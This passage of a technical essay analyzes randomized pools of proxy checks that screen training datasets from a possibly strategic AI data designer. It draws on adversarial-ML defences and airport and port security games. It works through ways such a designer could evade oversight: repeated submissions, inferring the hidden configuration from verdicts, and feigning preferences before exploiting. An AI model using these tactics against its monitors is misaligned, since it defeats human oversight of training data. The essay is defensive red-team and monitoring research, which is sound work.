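| 3 | 99% | 95% | 88% |
| 5 | Over 99.9% | 99% | 97% |

For 150 attempts to have a combined chance of success below 5%, each one must have less than a 0.035% chance of passing, or about 1 in 2,900. No pool discussed so far has a pass rate close to that low. An automated researcher that can submit 150 proposals without consequences will therefore almost certainly get a harmful dataset accepted if it tries to.

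The forecaster can limit the number of attempts, but it has to count them by designer, not by dataset. Otherwise a designer could get another attempt by changing one comma in the dataset. Copies of the same AI system should share one limit, because giving a thousand copies one attempt each is as dangerous as giving all thousand attempts to a single copy.

A forecaster with spare compute can also make second attempts harder by running both proxies on the next submission after a rejection and rejecting it if either raises an alarm. A harmful dataset gets past both proxies at most 18% of the time, so at least one of two attempts succeeds at most 50% + 50% × 18% = 59% of the time, instead of 75%.

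This extra check would take little compute if most designers are honest. With the earlier false alarm rates of 8% for A and 3% for B, the mixture rejects about 5% of harmless datasets, so few honest designers would need a second attempt. If the false alarms are independent, about 0.6% of honest designers would fail twice. The true share is probably higher, because a dataset that triggers one false alarm is more likely to trigger another, so the forecaster would still need a human reviewer for appeals.

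### What verdicts reveal about a lasting secret

A secret that the forecaster uses repeatedly leaks a little with every verdict. Suppose it has drawn A with probability 3/7 and keeps the result. If the designer submits dataset 1 and the forecaster rejects it, the designer can calculate the chance that the forecaster is using B:

$$\frac{\tfrac47 \times 80\%}{\tfrac47 \times 80\% + \tfrac37 \times 10\%} \approx 91\%$$

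The designer can learn which configuration was drawn without risking a harmful dataset. Configurations also differ in which harmless datasets they reject, so the designer can submit harmless data and observe the verdicts. If the verdicts contain no noise, three well-chosen submissions can be enough to identify one configuration out of eight. Numerical scores would reveal more than verdicts, so the forecaster should announce only the verdict.

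A larger secret can last longer if the forecaster limits submissions. Suppose any dataset the designer could choose in advance has at most a one-in-a-million chance of passing. After ten accept-or-reject verdicts, the designer has seen one of at most $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible sequences, and each sequence leads to one final dataset. The chance that the final dataset passes is therefore at most 1,024 in a million, or about 0.1%. With a pool of eight configurations, the same calculation does not guarantee any protection.

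A forecaster might want to keep test prompts secret and reuse them, because good prompts take time to write. *The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a way to reuse hidden data in ordinary data analysis. A *holdout* is data that an analyst sets aside to check results. If the analyst checks too often and adjusts the model each time, the model starts to fit the holdout's accidental features. In the paper's simulation with random labels, where the true accuracy was 50%, an ordinary holdout gave accuracies above 60%.

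Their method compares each result on the training data with the result on the holdout. If the two agree within a threshold that includes some random noise, the analyst sees only the training result and learns almost nothing about the holdout. If they disagree, the analyst sees the holdout result with noise added, and this uses up part of a fixed budget. The analyst can ask a very large number of questions as long as few of them reveal a disagreement.

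A forecaster could use public prompts as the training data and hidden prompts as the holdout. But the method needs a large holdout, probably thousands of prompts, whereas Ye and colleagues used 75 to 96 per behavior. It also guarantees only that the hidden prompts remain representative of the larger set they came from. If no prompt in that set reveals a particular harm, the forecaster will miss that harm however well it protects the prompts. A fresh draw is simpler and safer for choosing the configuration.

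### A designer who feigns other preferences

The designer can also mislead a forecaster that has to infer the designer's preferences from earlier submissions. In the last section, the forecaster knew those preferences and could choose a mixture that steered the designer towards less harmful data.

*Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) analyzes this for security games. One guard can protect either target A or target B, and the defender loses 1 if an attack succeeds. A successful attack is worth 3 to the attacker at A and 1 at B. A defender who knows these payoffs guards A 75% of the time and B 25%, which leaves the attacker indifferent between the targets. If the attacker breaks the tie in the defender's favor, it attacks A and gets 0.75 on average.

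Now suppose the attacker always behaves as if A were worth only 1. The defender learns the wrong preferences and guards each target half the time. The attacker still attacks A and gets 1.5, while the defender's expected loss doubles from 0.25 to 0.5.

Gan and colleagues prove that an attacker in such games can always do best by getting the defender to play its *maximin* strategy, which minimizes the defender's worst-case loss. The attacker can usually do this by pretending that the two sides' interests are exactly opposed. The defender could have calculated this strategy without observing the attacker, so it gains nothing from learning.

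The same trick works in the earlier forecasting example. With dataset 1, the designer gained 10 and the forecaster lost 2. With dataset 2, the designer gained 4 and the forecaster lost 10. The designer lost 4 when caught. The table shows what happens when the designer submits dataset 1, first honestly and then while pretending to want the most harm.

| | Honest designer | Feigning designer |
|---|---|---|
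| Probability of using A | 0.234 | 0.905 |
| Chance that dataset 1 passes | 36% | 83% |
| Designer's expected payoff | 1.09 | 7.67 |
| Forecaster's expected loss | 0.73 | 1.67 |

The pretense is convincing because a designer that really wanted the most harm would be indifferent between the two datasets at 0.905, so it could submit dataset 1 every time.

As a remedy, Gan and colleagues propose that the defender commit to a *policy*, a rule that fixes in advance how it will respond to each set of preferences it might infer. In their example, if the defender seems to face an attacker who values both targets equally, it guards A 50% of the time and B 49%. An attacker with those preferences would strictly prefer B, so an attacker pretending to have them must attack B too. The pretender then gets about 0.5, less than the 0.75 it would get by being honest.

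The forecaster could likewise use A with probability 0.89 instead of 0.905 whenever the designer seems to want the most harm. A designer with that goal would then choose dataset 2. A designer only pretending to have that goal would have to choose dataset 2 as well and would get −2.58, so pretending wouldn't be worth it. Against a designer that does want the most harm, this adjustment raises the forecaster's loss from 1.67 to 1.77.

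Gan and colleagues can compute the best policy efficiently for security games with a finite list of possible attacker types, though the problem is NP-hard for Stackelberg games in general. In their simulations with random types, ignoring manipulation made little difference. When they added a type whose interests were exactly opposed to the defender's, ignoring manipulation became much more harmful, and the best policy sometimes recovered nearly everything the defender would have gained from an honest attacker.

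All this assumes that the attacker keeps up the pretense forever. Gan and colleagues justify the assumption by noting that a sudden change would alert the defender. That is reasonable for poachers who come back every week, but less so for a data designer who needs only one success. In the forecasting example, a designer could pretend for months and then submit dataset 1 while the forecaster was using A with probability 0.89. The dataset would pass 82% of the time, and the designer might not care about alerting the forecaster.

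A forecaster that minimizes the soundness error doesn't try to learn the designer's preferences, so the designer can't mislead it about them. The designer can still exploit it if it uses past submissions to decide which datasets to guard against. Suppose the designer submits only data like dataset 1 for a year. If the forecaster then dropped dataset 2 from its table, it would always use B, and the designer could submit dataset 2 and pass 80% of the time. The forecaster should therefore keep dataset 2 in its table even if nobody has ever submitted anything like it.

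## Testing the scheme against a designer who optimizes against it

A forecaster may never find out which of its accepted datasets came from a strategic designer, so it can't judge its mixture from experience. It needs a red team that plays the designer as well as possible. Researchers who protect image classifiers have run such tests since at least 2017, and their randomized defences have often proved weaker than they seemed once someone attacked them properly.

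### What the red team should optimize

The red team should get everything the designer is assumed to have under Kerckhoffs's principle, including the pool, the code, the mixture and enough compute to run the proxies, but not the draw. It then searches for the harmful dataset most likely to pass, averaged over the draws. When the search ends, the forecaster freezes the dataset, trains the target model on it to confirm the harm, and measures how often the dataset passes on fresh draws.

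A common mistake is to test the mixture with datasets that the red team prepared for a single configuration. In the two-proxy example, A misses dataset 1 most often (90%), B misses dataset 2 most often (80%), and each has a 75% miss rate on dataset 3. The forecaster uses A with probability 3/7.

| What the red team optimizes against | Dataset it submits | Pass rate against the mixture |
|---|---|---|
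| A alone | 1 | 50% |
| B alone | 2 | 50% |
| The mixture | 3 | 75% |

A forecaster who ran only the first two tests would estimate the soundness error at 50% instead of 75%. A red team that targets A has no reason to submit dataset 3, because dataset 1 works better against A.

The fresh draws matter because a search favors datasets that passed by luck. Suppose the red team tries 100 datasets that each pass half the time, and tests each on ten draws. The most successful one will probably pass nine or ten times, but it will still pass only half the time on fresh draws. If the pool is small, the forecaster can also run every configuration on the frozen dataset and weight the results by the mixture's probabilities. This removes the randomness from drawing configurations and leaves only the noise within each run.

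To find out whether randomizing helps, the forecaster also has to test the best fixed configuration with the same effort. With 1,000 proxy runs, a red team can try 1,000 datasets against one proxy but only 100 against a pool of ten, since each dataset has to be tested on all ten. If the red team does worse against the pool, the smaller search may be part of the reason, and a designer with ten times the compute could try all 1,000 datasets against the pool. Repeating the test with larger budgets should show whether the difference lasts.

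A simple calculation can reveal that a red team has done badly. The designer can always prepare for one configuration and hope that the forecaster draws it, so

$$S(p) \;\ge\; \max_k \; p(k)\,\max_d e(k,d)$$

In the example, preparing for A succeeds at least 3/7 × 90% = 39% of the time, and preparing for B succeeds at least 4/7 × 80% = 46% of the time. A red team whose best dataset passes less than 46% of the time has missed the easy option of preparing for B.

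### Early random defences for image classifiers

Someone who attacks an image classifier usually looks for small changes to a picture by following the *gradient*, the direction in which the classifier's error rises fastest. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017) proposes randomly resizing and padding each picture before classifying it. The reasoning is the same as for a forecaster's hidden draw, since the attacker doesn't know the specific transformation when preparing the picture.

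This defence came second in a competition at NeurIPS 2017. But *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) points out that its creators had not tested it against attackers with full knowledge of the transformations. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) reports that a later attack that took the transformations into account overcame it.

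In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner described a more general problem, which they called *obfuscated gradients*. A defence can make the gradient too noisy for a standard attack to follow without making the classifier any harder to fool. Randomness is one source of this noise. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, write that Athalye and colleagues fooled most of the defences of the time by correcting for this. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more defences in 2020, although the creators of most of them had already tried attacks designed for their own defence.

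Gao, Shumailov and colleagues reach an even less favorable conclusion in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022). They find that most defenses that randomly transform the input contain too little randomness to stop even standard attacks, so an attacker may not need a special method.

They also describe a tradeoff between robustness and *invariance*, which means giving the same answer whatever the random transformation. An invariant classifier is reliable, but an attacker hardly needs to guess which transformation it will use. The same is true of a pool whose configurations always agree.

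According to Gao's conference slides, random defences do help in one way, by making *black-box* attacks harder. A black-box attacker can submit inputs and see the results but can't inspect the system. An outside data supplier might be in that position, but an AI system that designs data inside the company and can run the whole pool itself would not be.

### A defence that seemed to gain 13 points

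Pinot and colleagues appear to have avoided these mistakes. They trained their first classifier on attacked pictures, a method called *adversarial training*. They trained the second on pictures altered to fool the first, and the defender chose between the two at random. Their attacks took into account both classifiers and the probability of choosing each. On CIFAR-10, the pair classified 55% of pictures correctly under one attack, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone. Under another attack, it classified 53% correctly, an improvement of 18 percentage points.

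In 2022, two groups independently rebuilt the defence and attacked it more effectively: Dbouk and Shanbhag, and Zhang, Zhang and colleagues in *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting*. The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 pictures classified correctly under attack. The groups used different networks, so the columns aren't directly comparable.

| Defence and attack | Dbouk and Shanbhag | Zhang and colleagues |
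|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 45.7% | 45.1% |
| Random pair, attack on the first classifier only | – | 54.6% |
| Random pair, original attack | 61.1% | 60.7% |
| Random pair, improved attack | 40.7% | 37.4% |

Under the improved attacks, the random pair did worse than a single classifier. Dbouk and Shanbhag found the same with five types of network and on four image datasets. When they varied the probabilities on CIFAR-10, the defender did best by always using the first classifier. The second row of the table shows the result of a common mistake, which is to attack only one member of the pool. In that test, the pair appears to be 9.5 percentage points better than adversarial training, but it is actually 7.7 points worse.

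The original attack knew the mixture but failed because it didn't directly maximize the probability of an error. Instead, it maximized a stand-in that combined the two classifiers' numerical outputs. (The two refutations describe the stand-in somewhat differently.) Dbouk and Shanbhag show how this can fail when one change to a picture fools the first classifier and a different change fools the second. Either change succeeds half the time, but the original attack may produce a compromise between them that fools neither classifier, and the defender then counts the picture as safe.

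A red team for forecasts could make the same mistake. In this invented example, the forecaster tosses a coin to choose between two proxies. Each proxy measures how many percentage points a dataset adds to the rate of some unwanted behavior, and the forecaster rejects any dataset that scores above 10.

| | Rise measured by A | Rise measured by B | Average | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset X | 12 | 12 | 12 | 0% |
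| Dataset Y | 4 | 30 | 17 | 50% |

A red team that looked for the lowest average would submit X and report that nothing passes. Searching harder would not correct this mistake. When Dbouk and Shanbhag ran the original attack from ten random starting points, the random pair looked slightly stronger, at 63.0% instead of 61.1%.

A version of the earlier calculation would have shown that the measured 61% accuracy was impossible. In Dbouk and Shanbhag's reconstruction, the defender used the first classifier about 90% of the time. An attacker could fool the first classifier on 54% of the pictures and the second on all of them. By targeting the first classifier where possible and the second elsewhere, the attacker succeeds at least 0.9 × 54% + 0.1 × 46% ≈ 53% of the time, so the true accuracy under attack can't be above about 47%.

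Dbouk and Shanbhag also attacked a pool of three networks that other researchers had trained to have different weaknesses. An attack on any one network always fooled it, but the other two still got about 87% of the altered pictures right. Under attacks on one network at a time, a randomly drawn network would therefore be right about (0 + 87 + 87)/3 = 58% of the time. The older kind of attack, aimed at the whole pool, lowered accuracy to 43.4%, and Dbouk and Shanbhag's own attack lowered it to 14.9%.

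A forecaster who measures how much the misses in its pool overlap gets a figure like that 87%. The figure comes from datasets that nobody optimized against the whole pool, such as the side-effect datasets of Ye and colleagues. A designer looking for shared blind spots can find much more overlap than those datasets show.

### How much benefit remains

Lucas and colleagues tested whether the randomness in three published defences made them more robust. They made a deterministic copy of each by fixing its random numbers, then attacked both versions. One defence takes a vote among noisy copies of a picture. The original used 100 copies, but both versions were about equally robust with five or more. In another defence, fixing the numbers made almost no difference.

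The third defence, DiffPure, adds noise to a picture and then uses a generative model to clean it up. Its accuracy under attack fell from 88% to 67% when Lucas and colleagues used the same noise every time. Alternating between two noise patterns raised it to 83%, and three patterns restored it completely. The researchers conclude that most of the robustness comes from the cleaning. But a loss of 21 percentage points is substantial, and accuracy may have recovered quickly because the attack handled varying noise poorly. An attacker who knew all three patterns could in principle prepare for them together.

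They recommend making defences deterministic where possible, partly because a fixed system is easier to search thoroughly for weaknesses. A forecaster can measure how much secrecy helps by repeating the red-team test with the draw visible. In the two-proxy example with dataset 3, the pass rate should rise from 75% to 84%, so hiding the draw lowers it by 9 percentage points. If a real red team does no better when it can see the draw, the configurations may share blind spots, or the red team may not know how to use the information.

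Dbouk and Shanbhag followed their refutation with a more encouraging result in 2023. Their method trains each additional network on attacks against the whole current mixture, including the new network, so that every member has some resistance to attack. This method produced the random draw that matched a full ensemble with a quarter of the compute. With a larger network, ResNet-18, drawing one of four networks at random raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack from 48.7% to 52.1%.

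Much of this gain was possible without the new method. Dbouk and Shanbhag trained four networks independently from different starting weights, and choosing among them at random reached 51.4%. This suggests that ordinary variety can help when each network is reasonably strong, though here it added only about three percentage points.

These measured gains depend on the strength of the attack used in the test. Dbouk and Shanbhag used a version of the attack that had broken the earlier defence. They had proved that this attack finds a damaging change whenever one exists for linear classifiers that all classify the picture correctly, but they have no such guarantee for deep networks. A stronger attack might therefore lower the 52.1%.

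Later work still treats the problem as open. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Decoupled Visual Representation Masking* (2024) describes most random defences as easy to break with attacks on the expected result, and calls for preprocessing that can withstand them. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that there are only a few common ways to preprocess an input, so an attacker can approximate the defender's choice even when it varies. It proposes encrypting the file with a secret key before the detector sees it, which makes the number of possible choices enormous.

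A forecaster can't easily copy this idea, because a proxy trained on an encrypted dataset couldn't learn from the text the way the target model will.

The evidence from image classifiers therefore makes a gain of a few percentage points plausible and a much larger one doubtful, but it may not transfer well to forecasting. An image attacker can test thousands of changes within minutes, whereas a red team for datasets has to train models, so its failure to fool the forecaster will be weaker evidence that the forecaster is safe.

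### What a test can prove

A red team's success puts a lower bound on the soundness error. If one confirmed harmful dataset passes 40 of 60 fresh draws, its true pass rate, and therefore the soundness error, is at least about 55% at 95% confidence. The forecaster has to choose the dataset before making these draws. If it scores twenty datasets and reports the best, it needs to correct for the number of tries.

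Failure is harder to interpret. If a dataset passes with probability $m$, it fails $n$ independent trials in a row with probability $(1-m)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest pass rate that is still compatible with $n$ failures at 95% confidence:

$$m = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A hundred failures in a row rule out a pass rate above 3%, and 300 rule out one above 1%. The forecaster that allowed 150 attempts without penalty needed a pass rate below about 1 in 2,900 per attempt, and confirming that would take about 8,700 trials without a pass.

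The bound's scope depends on how the trials are sampled. Using 300 fresh draws for one dataset bounds that dataset's pass rate, while using one draw for each of 300 datasets bounds the average pass rate of the datasets this red team tends to produce. Neither method bounds the soundness error, because a dataset the red team never thought of might pass every time.

The 300 datasets may also be less independent than they look. If they are variations on five ideas, and each idea either works or doesn't, the forecaster has closer to five trials, which rule out only success rates above 45%. More draws would not help with this, but a second red team with a different approach might.

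### Held-out judges and evasion families

During its search, the red team needs a judge to check whether the trained model shows the harmful behavior. If the forecaster uses the same judge for the final label, some of the "harmful" datasets may merely exploit that judge's quirks. The risk is considerable. In work by Ye and colleagues, more than a quarter of the datasets that caused a behavior according to one judge failed a somewhat stricter test with another. The final label should come from a judge not used in the search, and ideally people should also read a sample of the answers.

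Results from a new judge can also mislead the forecaster. Suppose the forecaster adds a judge to its pool after the red team has finished, and the new judge catches every dataset that had passed before. The red team had no chance to prepare for this judge, but a designer who knows the new pool would. Before claiming an improvement, the forecaster should give the red team the new pool and let it search again.

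Developers can better test a repaired pool by withholding a whole family of evasions during the repair and using it only for the final test. They may be tempted to report success on the datasets that originally got through, but they added configurations specifically to catch those datasets.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) applies this kind of test to a different problem, detecting whether somebody is secretly training a model on a chip. Rahman and Tajdari built a classifier that uses signals such as the chip's power draw and temperature. They then developed 20 families of evasion strategies over five rounds. For each family, they trained the classifier on the other 19 and on ordinary workloads, then tested it on the family they had left out.

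The classifier averaged 95.2% accuracy on unseen strategies from evaders who had not inspected it. On unseen strategies from evaders who had studied an earlier version's internals, its accuracy ranged from 43% to 87%. It caught every strategy of either kind that it had trained on, so a test without held-out families would have shown 100%.

For a forecaster, 43% is the more relevant figure, because a strategic designer will choose the family that works best. Even 43% may be too favorable, because Rahman and Tajdari improved the classifier between the evaders' study of it and the final test, whereas a data designer who responds to the forecaster's current mixture moves last. The forecaster should therefore use held-out families to test whether a repair works beyond the cases that prompted it, and then let the red team attack the repaired pool.

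### Signs that a claimed benefit is false

- The red team optimized against one configuration, or against an older version of the pool.
- The pass rate stays flat or falls when the red team searches harder.
- The reported soundness error is lower than a designer could achieve by preparing for one configuration and hoping for the right draw.
- The red team does no better when it can see the draw.
- The forecaster compares the mixture with an average configuration instead of the best one.
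- False alarms rose at the same time, so a stricter threshold might explain the whole improvement.

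## What randomized security schedules at airports, on flights and in ports have shown

Security agencies have more practical experience of committing to a randomized strategy than designers of image classifiers, whose randomized defences have faced attackers only in the laboratory. Since 2007, the Los Angeles airport police, the US Federal Air Marshal Service and the US Coast Guard have adopted software that treats their scheduling as a Stackelberg game. Each agency commits to a set of probabilities, which an attacker might learn by watching, and a computer draws the schedule from them.

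In these games, each side's payoff depends only on which target the attacker chooses and whether a guard covers it at the time. Ordóñez, Tambe and colleagues, in *Deployed Security Games for Patrol Planning*, give an example in which the defender gets 5 for a covered target and −20 for an uncovered one, while the attacker gets −10 and 30. If a guard covers the target with probability $c$, the attacker can expect

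$$-10c + 30(1-c) = 30 - 40c$$

An attacker whose payoff from not attacking is zero will therefore attack only if $c$ is below 75%. Coverage corresponds to one minus the miss rate in forecasting, so deterring a data designer likewise requires a miss rate below 25%.

### Checkpoints and dogs at Los Angeles airport

The police at Los Angeles International Airport (LAX) have too few officers to check every road into the airport. In August 2007 they began using a program called ARMOR (Assistant for Randomized Monitoring over Routes) to place vehicle checkpoints, and a few months later they also used it to assign bomb-sniffing dogs to terminals. The largest game used to assign the dogs had 784 possible deployments, and each type of attacker had eight options, including not attacking.

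In *Deployed ARMOR Protection*, Pita, Jain and colleagues explain that the payoffs depend on the chance of catching an attacker on a given road, the damage an attack there would do, and the type of attacker. Heavy traffic makes attackers harder to catch. The police wanted four types of attacker in the model because a well-funded terrorist can do more damage than an amateur. The game isn't zero-sum, since even a captured attacker may benefit from the publicity. Experts supplied formulas for the payoffs so that officers don't have to enter them by hand. ARMOR solves a new game for each time slot.

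Suppose there are two checkpoints for three roads, and roads A and B lead to more valuable targets than road C. Pita and colleagues suggest that the program might assign a probability of 70% to A and B and 15% to each of the other two pairs, then draw one pair. An officer can force a checkpoint, forbid one, or require at least one within a set of time slots. If the officer forbids a checkpoint on C, the program always picks A and B, and an attacker who learns of the ban can safely use C.

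ARMOR warns officers who force an unlikely combination or forbid a likely one, but leaves the decision to them. Pita, Bellamane and colleagues report in *Security Applications* that officers rarely use the overrides, although the option was important for getting the police to accept the program.

### Air marshals and patrol boats

Air marshals are undercover officers who travel on passenger flights. Since October 2009, their service has used a program called IRIS (Intelligent Randomization in Scheduling) to assign them to international flights. The service can't choose the coverage of each flight separately, because a marshal has to fly a complete tour and can't board in Los Angeles if he is in New York. In an example by Ordóñez and colleagues, one marshal can fly either flights 1 and 2 or flights 2 and 3, so the service can't cover flights 1 and 3 half the time each without also covering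 flight 2.

In one test, estimating the payoffs flight by flight would have required 10,284 numbers, four for each of the week's 2,571 flights. The service instead entered 114 values for attributes that many flights share, and the program calculated the payoffs from those. Users can change the values for a single flight, draw several schedules from the same mixture, or edit a schedule by hand.

The Coast Guard has used a similar program to schedule boat patrols in the Port of Boston since April 2011. *PROTECT* (An, Shieh and colleagues, 2012) describes patrols that leave a base, visit several areas, and return within a fixed time, such as four hours. An earlier version, which let boats travel between almost any two targets, would have required travel times for hundreds of pairs and came across as micromanaging the crews. Grouping nearby targets into areas solved both problems.

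A risk analysis company estimated the payoffs for each target, taking into account deaths, injuries and economic damage. The probability $A$ that a patrol stops an attack depends on what the crew does at the target, since longer activities are more likely to catch an attacker. If stopping the attack is worth $R$ and failing to stop it is worth $P$, the Coast Guard's expected payoff is $AR + (1-A)P$. With $A = 0.5$, $R = 150$ and $P = -50$, this is 50. For simplicity, An and colleagues assumed that the attacker's payoff is the negative of the Coast Guard's.

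PROTECT was apparently the first such system in use to drop the assumption that attackers always choose their best option. It uses a *quantal response* model, in which better options are more likely but not certain. In its usual form, an attacker whose expected payoff from target $i$ is $U_i$ chooses that target with probability

$$q_i = \frac{e^{\lambda U_i}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda U_j}}$$

The number $\lambda$ measures how reliably the attacker picks the best option. If two targets have payoffs of 2 and 1, the attacker picks the better one 73% of the time for $\lambda = 1$ and 99% for $\lambda = 5$. An and colleagues report that schedules based on this model were more robust to various errors added in simulations than schedules that assumed a perfectly rational attacker.

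### Ticket inspections on the Los Angeles Metro

The Los Angeles Metro had no barriers at its stations, so passengers could board without a ticket and hope that no officer would check. *Game Theory for Security*, by Tambe, Jain and colleagues, cites an estimate that fare evasion cost $5.6 million a year, with about 300,000 riders a day. The sheriff's department tested a program called TRUSTS (Tactical Randomization for Urban Security in Transit Systems), which randomizes where and when officers inspect tickets. The program maximizes revenue from tickets and fines, so its payoffs are sums of money, whereas the payoffs for an attack on an airport rest on expert judgment.

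Patrols have to fit the train timetable, so in the first tests, officers who stopped to help lost travelers or to arrest someone could no longer follow the rest of their schedule. The remedy, as Tambe, Jiang and colleagues describe in *Computational Game Theory for Security*, was to give officers a smartphone that updates the schedule after each interruption.

### Judging a defence that hardly anyone attacks

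Attacks on airports are so rare that years may pass without one, whether the defence is good or bad. *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) proposes a way to judge how well such a defence works. It is meant to reduce the number of attacks, the damage they do, and the money spent on security, but these are hard to measure. Nobody can count the attacks a patrol deterred or the weapons that got past a checkpoint. Turning the system off on some days for comparison would be impractical and possibly unethical.

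Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend combining several kinds of test. The table gives their ratings for six kinds, and the last column adds a rough forecasting equivalent for each.

| Test | Accuracy | Cost | Equivalent for a forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game-theoretic analysis | High | Low | Computing the soundness error from measured miss rates |
| Simulated attacks | High | Low | Running known harmful datasets through the pool |
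| Experiments with volunteers | Medium | Medium | Asking people to choose the dataset most likely to pass |
| Counting foiled attacks | Low | Low | Counting rejected datasets that prove harmful |
| Red team | Low | High | Searching for new datasets that pass |
| Expert review | Low | Medium | Letting outsiders review the pool and the drawing procedure |

"Accuracy" here means precision more than truth. A calculation gives the same precise answer every time, even if its assumptions are wrong.

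In the most striking result, Pita and colleagues used the model to compare ARMOR's mixture with one that gave every deployment of the dogs the same probability. On a Friday, six dog teams with equal probabilities gave the police an expected payoff of −1.47. Three teams scheduled by ARMOR gave 1.37, and six gave 4.50. With the same number of teams, ARMOR's mixture could not have done worse, because it is by definition the best one for the payoffs and attackers in the model. Nothing guaranteed that three teams would beat six, but that result is informative only if the model is roughly right. It also depends on how much the terminals differ, since three teams could not have beaten six if all the terminals had been alike. For the forecaster with two proxies, the best mixture has a soundness error of 50%, only slightly better than the fair coin's 55%.

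Taylor and colleagues also describe experiments in which volunteers played a game about pirates and treasure, modeled on an attack on an LAX terminal, and earned more money if they played well. Some knew the defender's probabilities exactly, while others had incomplete information or none. ARMOR's mixture beat equal probabilities in every condition, often by a large margin. This is better evidence than the calculation because real people made the choices. Some newer strategies did even better by exploiting players' mistakes, but a forecaster facing an AI designer should be wary of relying on human mistakes.

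In January 2009, officers at ARMOR's checkpoints found firearms in seven stops, including 22 guns in one stop, and made five arrests. Taylor and colleagues call these figures encouraging but not conclusive. The increased number of checkpoints is a simpler explanation than better probabilities for choosing roads. Before ARMOR, the police had run only one checkpoint a day, and a larger budget now allowed them to run several. More checkpoints would probably find more guns however the police chose the roads. Most of these drivers are also unlikely to have studied the schedule.

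Experts have mostly been positive. Police chiefs at LAX said ARMOR had made the airport safer, and a group of Israeli transport security experts called ARMOR a key part of the airport's defences. The air marshals adopted IRIS after what Pita and colleagues describe as an extensive internal review, which outsiders can't easily check.

A team of mock attackers analyzed patrols from before and after PROTECT's introduction. The U.S. Coast Guard says that the patterns in Boston's earlier schedules disappeared and that boats patrolled high-value sites more often. This is good evidence that the schedules improved, though it doesn't show that they prevented an attack. Boston may also have been an easy case, because planners chose it as the test port partly for its relatively simple geography, according to Defense Media Network.

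Fare evasion is easier to study because officers encounter it every day. In *Game-Theoretic Security Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty*, Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues (2014) note that earlier models produced fixed schedules. Their model could handle interruptions, which allowed them to run a controlled experiment on Metro trains, one of the first of its kind. They report that the results supported their model and showed a concrete benefit from game-theoretic schedules. This is the most direct field evidence for such schedules, but fare evaders risk little and need little planning, so the results are weaker evidence of how a mixture performs against a careful opponent.

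A related trial against crime on the Metro was much smaller. An and Tambe report in *Stackelberg Security Games (SSG) Basics and Application Overview* that two teams of two officers each patrolled seven stations for two hours at a time over two days. They wrote five citations and made two arrests. The trial had no comparison group, so it mainly shows that officers could follow the schedule.

A forecaster can get better evidence than the airport police can. A red team at an airport might get hurt, so some guards have to know about the test in advance, and the test is hard to repeat. A red team that designs datasets can run the same test hundreds of times on small models. Taylor and colleagues see a similar advantage in fraud detection, where investigators can often tell afterwards which cases the system got wrong and companies can try several strategies on the same data. A forecaster can take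 last year's datasets, train a model on each, and check what decision every configuration would have produced. These methods don't help with harms that nobody has a test for.

### From probabilities to patrols

Before ARMOR, the LAX police put their checkpoint on a different road each day in a fixed order that eventually repeated. An attacker who wrote down the order could predict the next day's road. Ordóñez and colleagues note that people tend to fall into patterns even when they try to randomize. Similarly, if a forecaster uses proxy A with probability 3/7 and proxy B otherwise, the same proxy will come up all five times in about one in thirteen sets of five draws. Staff choosing by hand would probably avoid such streaks, which would make their next choice easier to guess.

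Overrides can do similar damage. Suppose the staff like a dataset that A misses 90% of the time and B misses 20% of the time. If they may redraw once whenever the computer picks B, they get A 67% of the time instead of 43%, and the dataset's chance of passing rises from 50% to 67%. IRIS users can draw several schedules from one mixture, which may be harmless if they only want to avoid practical problems. A forecaster should not allow repeated draws, because the people who dislike a draw may have an interest in the verdict.

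Banning overrides could lead staff to abandon the scheme, given how much the option mattered to the police. Letting staff add checks but never replace the drawn one is a reasonable compromise. At an airport, forcing a checkpoint on one road can leave another road open, but a forecaster can run a second proxy as well as the drawn one and reject the dataset if either flags it. This only takes more compute and rejects some more harmless datasets. In the example, the dataset would get past both proxies only 18% of the time if their noise is independent.

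Training runs can crash, just as Metro patrols can be interrupted. If B crashes one time in five and the staff use A instead, the dataset's chance of passing rises from 50% to 58%. The forecaster can avoid this by always rerunning the configuration it drew, which is simpler than recomputing a patrol after an arrest.

Payoffs are a bigger problem for the police than for a forecaster who minimizes the soundness error, because that forecaster needs only miss rates. Taylor and colleagues warn that changing the payoffs arbitrarily can change the best schedule arbitrarily. When they multiplied all the police's losses from successful attacks by four, the probabilities stayed the same for one or three checkpoints and changed slightly for two. Because this test scaled every loss by the same factor, it doesn't show what happens if experts misjudge one terminal relative to the others.

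Physical attackers also have trouble learning the mixture. If police put a checkpoint on a road on 43% of mornings, an observer would need about 380 mornings to estimate that figure to within 5 percentage points. Tambe and colleagues call it "clearly simplistic" to assume that attackers know the probabilities perfectly or learn them after a fixed period of watching, since surveillance takes effort and an attacker may act on partial knowledge. This difficulty does little to help the forecaster, because an AI designer inside the company may know the mixture without observing any draws.

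### How datasets differ from terminals and flights

An and Tambe describe the airport and port games as having fixed, separate targets that change little over months. The air marshals have thousands of flights to protect, but they have a list of them. Their difficulty is that the defender can combine tours in too many ways to list. By contrast, a forecaster might have ten configurations, while the designer can produce too many kinds of dataset to list.

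The attribute method that saved the air marshals so much work is therefore less useful to a forecaster. A new flight to a familiar country resembles earlier flights in the ways that affect its value, but a forecaster can know a new dataset's topic, length and style without knowing which proxies will miss it.

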